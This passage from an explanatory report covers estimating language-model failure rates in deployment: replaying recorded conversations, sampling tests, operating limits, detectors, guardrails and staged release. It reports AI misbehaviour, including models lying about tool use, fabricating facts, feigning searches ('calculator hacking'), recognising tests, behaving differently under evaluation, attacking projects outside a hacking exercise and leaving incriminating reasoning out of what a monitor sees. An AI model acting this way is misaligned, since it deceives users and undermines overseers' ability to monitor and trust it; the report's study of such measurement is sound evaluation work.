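| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |

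These seven kinds do not make good demand classes, because the requests within them vary too much. Among the requests Bugaud counts as labour abuses, the open models never helped to exploit migrant workers but helped with 84.4% of requests to monitor employees. A deployer with the exact figure for "labour" could still badly misjudge how often a model would help its own users.

Among the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on at most 1.7% of requests in any category, so the mix of requests had little effect on its overall failure rate. GPT-4.1 failed on 35% of requests in two categories and on none in four others, so its overall rate still depended heavily on the mix.

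Bugaud chose the seven kinds partly because he expected them to differ, so the range is probably wider than a random selection would give. Gemma 3 itself judged the answers. A second model's judgments closely matched, but no person checked either set. The open models ran in a compressed form without a system prompt, whereas the commercial ones ran inside GitHub's Copilot, with any filters the supplier had added. The difference between the two columns therefore cannot be attributed to the models alone.

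### Rankings and failure rates

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, although the evidence so far suggests that a good record is a poor guide to a new use. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared the scores of dozens of openly available models on a range of standard benchmarks. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first reflected general ability. So few factors would not explain so much of the variation if performance on each kind of task were unrelated to performance on the others.

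The result supports carrying over a ranking of models, but not their failure rates. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and 30%, 40% and 50% in a product. Correlation is unaffected when every model's score drops by the same amount, so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated even though the best model's failure rate has risen from 10% to 50%.

The weighted sum shows why rankings can survive a change of profile. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the failure probabilities of models A and B on demands of class i. The difference between their overall failure probabilities is

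Q_A − Q_B = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + pₘ(aₘ − bₘ)

If A fails less often than B in every class, each term is negative or zero, so A is at least as good as B under any profile. We can therefore choose between them without knowing the profile, but A's own failure probability still depends on it.

In Bugaud's results, Llama 3.3 gave harmful help less often than Mistral Nemo in all seven categories, so it would be the safer choice for any mix of them. But its rate of harmful help ranged from 0% for environmental crime to 51.7% for surveillance. Across all five open models, the rankings in any two categories had an average correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order.

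All 21 of those correlations were positive. Treating them as independent, Bugaud puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in two million. But they come from only seven rankings of the same five models, so the evidence for a stable order is weaker than it looks, though still considerable.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Even with this careful attempt to reproduce the same usage profile, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though their ranking hardly changed.

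Rankings sometimes change. They are most stable when the models differ greatly in ability, as in large collections of small and large models, but a deployer usually chooses among a few strong ones. In the reading tests used for HIP-LLM, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the easier questions but far behind on the harder ones. In the medical trial, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions from the full scenario, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation. The differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance, so the trial shows only that the models' original order did not help predict how they would do with people.

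A deployer choosing between two suppliers may need only a ranking, but needs a failure rate to decide whether either model is good enough to use. Benchmark scores could help predict that rate if researchers had measured several models both on the benchmark and in the deployer's product, and found a consistent relationship between the results. In the medical trial, the exam scores had no such relationship with how well people did.

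## Estimating a model's failure rate from recorded use

A company that runs a popular chatbot can replay its users' recorded conversations through a new model before releasing it, and count the failures. OpenAI described a method for this, *Deployment Simulation*, in June 2026. A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale with its own usage records.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. It has five steps:

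1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model (GPT-5.2 in this case), and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the old model's reply and have the new model write its own.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another model grade every new reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
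5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 were for harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the rest were for deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

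GPT-5.4 is the best test because the researchers made their forecasts for it before seeing the results. They registered one set in March 2026, before the model's release, and a second on 20 April, after improving the simulation and a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

### How good the forecasts were

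Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of messages that had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than its predecessor, one might expect it to fail more often in use. The second was that every rate would stay the same.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Among the harmful-content categories that both methods covered, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism, where no version failed on any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. A developer also can't know before release which rates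 will change this much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
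| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Calculated from the published rates, the median error was about 1.5-fold for both forecasts. The largest error was 21-fold for the simulation and about fivefold for the unchanged rates.

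The average score depends heavily on single categories. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. The simulation did better mainly where rates changed substantially, in eight of the 11 categories with at least a 1.5-fold change but only three of the other nine. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

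Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates across three releases. The correlation is this high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published data for GPT-5.4 alone, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's predictions and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. However, a search of simulated replies would have found the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. It was the only important new kind of misbehaviour in the period, so it provides little evidence of how many others the search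 would catch.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live product accurately. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If F is the original forecast, R is the real rate and G is the simulated rate on the new conversations, then

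R/F = (G/F) × (R/G)

The first factor, G/F, is the effect of the changed conversations, and the second, R/G, is the effect of the imperfect copy, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both R and G. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, R/F is about 21, so the imperfect copy must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

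In the weighted sum, OpenAI's largest errors came from the q's (the imperfect copy), not the p's (the changed conversations). This helps developers, who can improve the copy but can't control what users ask. But the limit of 2.5 comes from one change of model within one product over a few months, so it doesn't show how much the conversations would change in a different product.

Recorded use is hardest to reproduce accurately for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in a single task. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this second model a copy of the code, the original conversation, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the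 simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time.

Improving the simulation can also make old forecasts impossible to check. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI says it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed the simulation so much. The card offers some support for the method in coding. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored its own staff's use.

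### When a model knows it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues in the conventional evaluations were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

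This matters if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of tasks that it takes for tests and 2% of all others. An evaluation that it always recognises will report a failure rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes one real task in 20 for a test, its failure rate in use will be

(0.05 × 0.1%) + (0.95 × 2%) ≈ 1.9%

Recognisable tests are in effect a separate demand class, which users seldom send.

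The numbers in this example are invented, and it is hard to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 26.8% of cases in tests designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use. A monitoring model rated the influence of such thoughts on GPT-5.2's decisions as much greater in these tests than in ordinary conversations. But the ratings were based on GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the decisions.

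The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that during difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell whether this affected the model's actions, or whether the model would also attack real projects.

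Newer models still sometimes show awareness of being evaluated when the test replays recorded tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks through Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Without the tasks in which either model wrote that it might be in a test, Astra's results still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol's.

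That comparison suggests that Astra does behave better, but it can remove only the suspicions that the models wrote down. The monitor also relies on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

### Forecasts from public conversations

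Researchers outside OpenAI, who can't use its private records, can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT use.

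Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts were within about threefold of the real rates on average. In the main study, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. Individual forecasts could be much less accurate. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% were within about elevenfold (1.04 orders of magnitude). The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a product meets a limit of one failure in 1,000.

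The forecasts were worst for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures are presumably different kinds of average, with a few extreme errors dominating the 37-fold figure. The forecasts were weak for these six categories because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and people were not yet using ChatGPT for long tasks with many tools.

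WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same demands. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge model found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. This agrees with earlier evidence that rankings carry over better than failure rates. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

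### What vendors publish, and what deployers still lack

Most of the evidence for Deployment Simulation comes from conversations unlike a deployer's. The main study excluded conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and all use through the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Successive versions of ChatGPT serve largely the same users in the same product, so the usage profile changes little. But a company that builds the model into a tax-advice tool or a hospital's booking system changes the instructions, the documents and the users all at once.

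Separate simulations of coding agents used tasks from OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI says the results are mainly a guide to risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

The failures counted may also not be the ones the deployer needs to measure. OpenAI, for example, counts a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning identifies it as untrue. A wrong tax deadline that the reasoning did not identify as untrue would not count, though that error might matter most to the deployer.

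System cards usually report results on difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average use. The Deployment Simulation study reports GPT-5.4's error rates for both difficult prompts and average use, which shows how much the two can differ.

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in real use | Hard-prompt rate as multiple of real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
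| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.011% | 0 |

No single conversion factor would turn the hard-prompt results into failure rates. Violence looks like a much bigger problem than sexual content on the hard prompts, but in real use sexual content was eight times as common as violence.

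The real-use rates are more informative, but they depend on both the users' behaviour and the model's. A rate of 39 hateful replies per 100,000 could mean that many people ask for such material and the model nearly always refuses, or that few ask and it often complies. Williams and colleagues do not break the rates down by task or type of user, so a deployer can't reweight them for its own usage profile.

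WildChat provides the conversations themselves, so a deployer could pick out those that resemble how its own product is used and replay them. The deployer might find hundreds of requests to rewrite an email, but probably few that resemble the work of a specialised agent.

### Testing 300 of a deployer's own tasks

A deployer with records of its own use can measure the model's failure rate directly. It draws tasks at random from its logs, with its users' permission, runs them through the version of the product it plans to use, and has competent people check the results. The sample reflects the deployer's own mix of tasks and wording, so the deployer doesn't need to list the demand classes first.

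If a model completes 300 tasks without failing, the usual formula gives an upper limit of just under 1% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. A few failures would raise that limit, but the sample would still be useful.

| Failures in 300 tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

A deployer that finds three failures but needs a bound of 1% would have to plan a larger test. About 775 tasks with at most three failures would be enough. It shouldn't keep adding tasks until the result meets the bound, because repeated checking makes it more likely to pass by luck. It also needs a fresh sample if it rewrites its instructions to fix the three failures.

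Such a bound is valid only if the tasks are independent and the checkers reliable. To help keep the tasks independent, the deployer should take only one from each conversation and limit how many come from any one customer.

A test this small can't measure rare misbehaviour. Calculator hacking occurred in 35 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, so a deployer whose model had the same rate would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For failures this rare, most deployers depend on the vendor, whose simulation also has a limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

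Before launch, the company has no logs of people using the product. It may have records of the work the product will take over, such as emails to its support staff, but people may write differently to a chatbot. A small pilot would give better evidence.

### Reweighting a vendor's results

If a vendor reports a separate failure rate for each kind of task, and tested each kind with ordinary examples, a deployer can estimate its overall failure rate by multiplying each rate by that kind's share of its own use and adding the results. Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer customers' messages, and the vendor has tested three kinds of message equally often.

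| Kind of message | Vendor's failure rate | Shop's share | Adds to shop's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Returns | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Complaints | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| All | 6.7% | 100% | 3.3% |

The vendor's average of 6.7% is twice what the shop should expect, if the failure rate for each kind carries over. The scale factor can adjust a confidence bound similarly, but neither calculation accounts for the shop's own documents or how its customers write.

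The shop can check this with its own 300 tasks, where a 3.3% failure rate would produce about ten failures. If it finds 25, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the shop should trust its own result over the vendor's. If it finds ten, the vendor's figures are probably about right overall, though some could be too high for one kind of message and too low for another, and the errors could cancel out.

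A random sample would contain only about 30 complaints. Even with no failures among them, the failure rate for complaints could be as high as 9.5%. If mishandled complaints are especially costly, the shop should test more of them, perhaps 150. When it calculates the overall rate, it must still count complaints as 10% of use, or the extra tests will make the product look worse than it is.

### When to test again

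The deployer should test again whenever the model version, instructions, tools or documents change, and from time to time even when it has changed nothing. Williams and colleagues found that, in most of OpenAI's categories, rates varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt and other settings during those periods, so changing use may explain only part of the variation.

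Changes in the mix are easy to monitor because tasks can be counted by kind without checking any answers. If complaints rise to 30% of the shop's messages and order-status questions fall to 40%, the expected failure rate rises from 3.3% to 6.1%. A kind of task that was not in the original sample must be tested separately.

Regular samples of 300 tasks will reveal only large changes in the failure rate. Suppose a product normally fails on 1% of tasks, and the deployer investigates whenever a sample contains seven or more failures. While the rate stays at 1%, about 3% of samples will trigger a false alarm. If the rate rises to 3%, about four in five samples will trigger an investigation, but a sample will usually miss a rise to 1.5%.

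When a vendor announces a new version, the deployer can replay the same recorded tasks through both the old and the new model. Any flaw in the replay then affects both, and if it affects them equally, the deployer can estimate

new real rate ≈ old real rate × (new replayed rate / old replayed rate)

This can help, as OpenAI's harassment figures show. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000, and its simulated rate was 37.6. For GPT-5.4, the original forecast was the simulated rate of 36.5. The formula raises it to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine harmful-content categories for which Williams and colleagues published all these figures, the improvement is small, with the average error falling from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. The adjusted forecast is worse for non-violent wrongdoing, so the deployer should still check a sample of live results after the switch.

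## Keeping use within tested limits, and telling deployers what they are

When a deployer can't estimate how often a model will fail on some kind of demand, it can try to keep those demands away from the model. Suppose the online shop, which receives order questions, returns and complaints, passes all complaints to its staff. The shop expected the model to fail on 15% of complaints, so without them the model's expected failure rate falls from 3.3% to 2%, but staff have to answer a tenth of the messages.

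The shop also has to recognise complaints when they arrive, and some customers will ask about a parcel and complain only after reading the answer. If the shop overlooks one in five complaints, the model's failure rate will be about 2.3%. A limit on use therefore helps only if someone can state it and notice when a demand falls outside it.

### Operational design domains

Makers of driverless cars call such a limit an *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions they designed the car for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly called for declared operating limits for rocket equipment. California in effect narrowed Waymo's domain when it barred the company's cars from freeways.

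A domain defines which conditions may occur but not how often, so it can't replace a usage profile. Even if the wholesaler and the builder who bought the same invoice program both stayed within a domain of typed, scanned and handwritten invoices, the builder's failure rate would be 68 times the wholesaler's.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed writing such domains for AI in general. She argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general model as a whole, because it has too many possible applications. In aviation, she points out, authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, even where the same risk appears in several uses. An assessment has four steps:

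1. The assessor names the application, such as health, law or finance.
2. The assessor works through the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the organisation's assets.
3. For each combination, the assessor records possible hazards, what would trigger them and what they would lead to. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represented some groups of patients. Using it on darker skin triggers the hazard, and the effect is a missed cancer.
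4. The assessor rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, adds safeguards and rates it again, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The questions are useful. In the trial of medical chatbots, for example, an assessor who had asked who would describe the symptoms and read the advice might have expected people using the models to do worse than the models did alone. But the fourth step needs likelihoods, and Khlaaf leaves determining them to other research. Her example of an "occasional" hazard covers likelihoods from one in 1,000 to one in ten, a range too wide for most decisions about launching a product.

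Khlaaf also considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, because software fails systematically. But as Littlewood argued, testers can sample demands to estimate how often systematic faults cause failures. A written domain would define the demands to sample from, so her proposal fits better with statistical testing than she suggests.

### Writing limits for open-ended language

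A carmaker can state many limits as quantities a sensor can measure, such as wind speed or rainfall, but nobody can list every sentence a chatbot should accept. A limit like "questions about returns" depends on meaning and has unclear boundaries. For example, a customer who wants to send back a heater that burned the carpet is asking about a return, making a complaint and possibly starting a legal claim.

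Limiting what the system can do is easier. The shop can let its model read order records but not change them, or cap refunds at 50 pounds. These limits hold whatever the customer writes. They rule out some failures and reduce the losses from others, although the model may still give wrong answers just as often.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools or machines. The domain it defines covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, circumstances such as the time of day, who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. Within that domain, further limits control how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint.

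In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit three rooms, check that the people there are well and bring water if they need it. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system cancels that visit. A corridor is poorly lit, so the robot may use it only at reduced speed. The system can check these conditions without interpreting much language. But these checks don't show whether the robot will understand a confused resident who says she has already had a drink.

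Companies may object that they choose general models because these can handle requests nobody planned for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) acknowledges that holding a system to its declared domain at run time makes it less widely useful and stops it from generalising to new situations.

Khlaaf's proposal partly avoids the objection because it sets limits for each product. The same model could serve a hundred narrow products, each with its own limits and assessment. This would suit the shop but not a general assistant, which people use for almost anything. Khlaaf's list has 17 fields of application, and health alone includes both booking an appointment and judging whether a headache is an emergency. The supplier of a general assistant could still publish which uses it has tested and how often the model failed,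 without forbidding the others. Users would then know when they were using the model for something untested.

### How detectors of unfamiliar input work

An *out-of-distribution detector* tries to recognise inputs that differ from the ones a model learned from. Hodge and colleagues survey detectors for autonomous systems. Three common methods are:

- *Distance.* The detector measures how far a new input lies from the training examples and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold.
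- *Reconstruction.* Engineers train a network to compress familiar inputs and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error raises an alarm.
- *Confidence.* The detector looks at the probability the model assigns to its preferred answer and raises an alarm if that probability is low.

The confidence method takes little computing, but a model can assign high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. In one comparison in the survey, no method of this kind was best on every dataset and model, although the simplest did best overall. Engineers can build the detector into the model or run it separately. A separate detector gives a more independent judgement but needs more computing.

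A detector that compares inputs with the training images may miss some that the model gets wrong. Suppose a company builds a car for Europe, with a model that recognizes road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a third sign despite having enough images of it. The detector has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign but is unlikely to flag the third, because it resembles the training images.

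Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are also hard to detect. Hodge and colleagues describe this as an open problem, though they cite a method that recognised such images with over 90% accuracy. The method needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but someone had to know in advance which classes might appear.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". An alarm from a detector means only that the evidence for the system's safety no longer covers the situation, and the system may still handle it well. Even a highly accurate detector doesn't by itself make the system safe.

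For a deployer of a foundation model, the training data may be the wrong thing to compare requests with. That data is so broad that few requests will differ much from it, yet the deployer may have tested only 300 tasks. Bensalem and colleagues similarly point out that out-of-distribution detectors show whether an input departs from the training data, but not whether the system is inside its operational design domain. The deployer could instead compare each request with the tasks it has tested, but similarly worded requests can still differ in important ways. An employee and a self-employed person might both ask a tax adviser, "Can I deduct the cost of my desk?", and need different answers.

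A detector can in principle reduce how much an untested class of demands adds to the failure bound. In the earlier example, an untested class with 2% of the demands raised the bound from 0.001 to about 0.021. If a detector kept nine-tenths of those demands away from the program, the class would add only 0.002 and the bound would be about 0.003. But to establish the nine-tenths figure, engineers need examples of the new kind of demand, and they could use those examples to test the program itself.

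### Checks on conversations

Many products based on language models use a simpler check, a filter that sorts messages into fixed categories such as hate speech or self-harm and blocks some of them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that such filters can miss subtle harm, implicit bias and harm in other languages. A stricter threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

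Checking one message at a time also misses problems that build up over a conversation. A tutoring model may begin at the right level and gradually become too advanced or repetitive, even though no single reply breaks a rule. Ramnauth and colleagues use a second model to check each proposed reply against written rules, taking into account the conversation so far. It can block a reply, have the first model write another, or redirect the conversation. They have applied the system to small talk, autism therapy at home, and calming pupils in schools, but say it can't provide absolute guarantees.

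They also describe a trade-off between how many situations a check covers and how strongly it enforces its rules. For example, software can guarantee that a model's output is formatted as a date, but not that the date is correct. An instruction to respond sensitively to distress covers far more situations, but the model may not follow it.

Several checks can work together. Bensalem and colleagues want one before the agent's plan meets the world, one after sensors have read the surroundings and one while the agent acts, because the necessary information arrives at different times. If each check's guarantee holds with probability at least 0.99, all three hold with probability at least

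1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97

This is true even if the checks tend to fail together. But someone still has to establish the 0.99 for the conditions the agent will work in, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such figures from dependent records as an open problem.

### Why a check needs a safe fallback

Ariane 5's inertial units detected the failed conversion, and the filter on the HAKUTO-R lunar lander flagged the measured altitude as unusual. In both cases, the response helped destroy the vehicle.

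A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the response. Suppose 100 of 10,000 demands are unfamiliar. The model fails on half of these and on one in 1,000 of the familiar ones. A detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar demands and mistakenly flags 5% of the familiar ones. The product sends every flagged demand to a fallback.

| Arrangement | Model's failures | Fallback's failures | Total |
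|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Detector, fallback fails on 1% | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Detector, fallback fails on 10% | 14 | 59 | 73 |

The detector cuts failures by two-thirds if the fallback is good, but increases them if the fallback is poor. The break-even point is a fallback that fails on about 8% of the demands it receives. The fallback matters so much because 495 of the 585 demands it handles are false alarms, which the model would almost always have handled correctly.

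A car outside its tested limits can often stop at the roadside, and a chatbot can ask for more information, pass the request to a person or decline to answer. Declining is harmless if someone wants a recipe, but it may be dangerous if they have symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. A rocket can't stop in flight, so the Ariane Board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates.

Driverless cars often have one channel that proposes a manoeuvre, a checker that approves or rejects it, and a fallback channel that takes over if needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that this arrangement is hard to evaluate because, if the checker makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, nobody knows whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on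 their simulation.

The shop can find out more easily by having the model draft replies to diverted messages, without sending them, and asking staff to judge the drafts. This would show how many diversions were unnecessary. The shop should also check some of the messages it did not divert, since the ones the detector missed will be among them.

### Staged release

A company can also release a system in stages, extending its use only if earlier stages go well. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calculates how much confidence this approach can justify for driverless vehicles.

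They begin with the probability P that the vehicle has no dangerous design faults. If it has none, it will never cause a mishap of the kind they are considering. If it has some, let s be its chance of getting through the first period without a mishap. After a clean first period, the probability that a further period k times as long will also be clean is

(P + (1 − P) × sᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × s)

Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value lies between the extremes, because a very faulty vehicle would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a very rare fault will probably avoid a mishap in the next period too.

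Take P = 0.92 and a future period five times as long as the past one. The worst value of s is about 0.69, which gives

(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 0.95

After two months without a mishap, the company can therefore be 95% confident of avoiding one for the next ten months if the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, total driving increases with the square of time, and the company can be 95% confident for only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past period, or 1.45 times in this case. The table shows how many more months, to the nearest month, a company can be 95% confident of avoiding a mishap after a first year without one.

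| Initial probability of no dangerous faults | Further months, fixed fleet | Further months, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 60 | 17 |
| 82% | 12 | 5 |
| 72% | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

Faster expansion shortens the period ahead for which a company can be confident. Suppose a company with the highest initial confidence in the table has added cars at a steady rate for five years and then doubles its production. The period ahead for which it has 95% confidence drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

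The results depend heavily on the initial probability, which is a judgement about how well the developers did their work. Bishop and colleagues mention Ariane 5, whose control system was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software, which had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start. Expensive development and verification had not prevented either fault.

They also doubt that anyone could be confident that complex software relying on machine learning has no faults. The method is more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when the car approaches an obstacle too quickly. It can also work for a system that may have faults, if those faults would cause failures so rarely that the risk over the period is negligible.

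A chatbot that gives a wrong answer once in a hundred replies meets neither condition. Under this method, a single mishap would destroy all confidence in the product. A staged release can still help, but its purpose at each stage becomes to limit how many people a failure could affect and to estimate the failure rate from a sample of tasks. The deployer would expect some failures and need to decide beforehand how many would stop the expansion.

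The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Staged releases often break this assumption, because companies tend to start with the easiest uses. Their own employees try a chatbot before the public does, and Waymo's cars carried passengers on city streets before freeways. Success in one stage supports more use of the same kind. For a new kind of use, the company has to start counting again or justify carrying over part of the old record, as with the car that moved from winter to summer driving.

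Later work on conservative Bayesian inference covers some changes of vehicle and environment, but reliability claims also depend on how failures are logged. A checker can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and some logs record both only as "failure". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* finds that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A company planning a staged release should therefore decide what to record before the first stage, since it may not be able to recover missing details later.

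### What the EU requires suppliers to disclose

Deployers could set better limits if they knew what their suppliers had tested. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Under the Act, a company that builds a general-purpose model into an AI system is a *downstream provider*, and one that uses an AI system in its work is a *deployer*. A company that builds a product and also uses it may be both.

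Article 53 of the Act requires the model's provider to give downstream providers enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its input and output formats, and information about training and test data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

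The minimum contents don't include a failure rate for any task. A downstream provider could argue that it needs one to understand a model's limitations, but the Act doesn't explicitly require one. The table compares the minimum contents with what OpenAI has published about its recent models in system cards and its study of Deployment Simulation.

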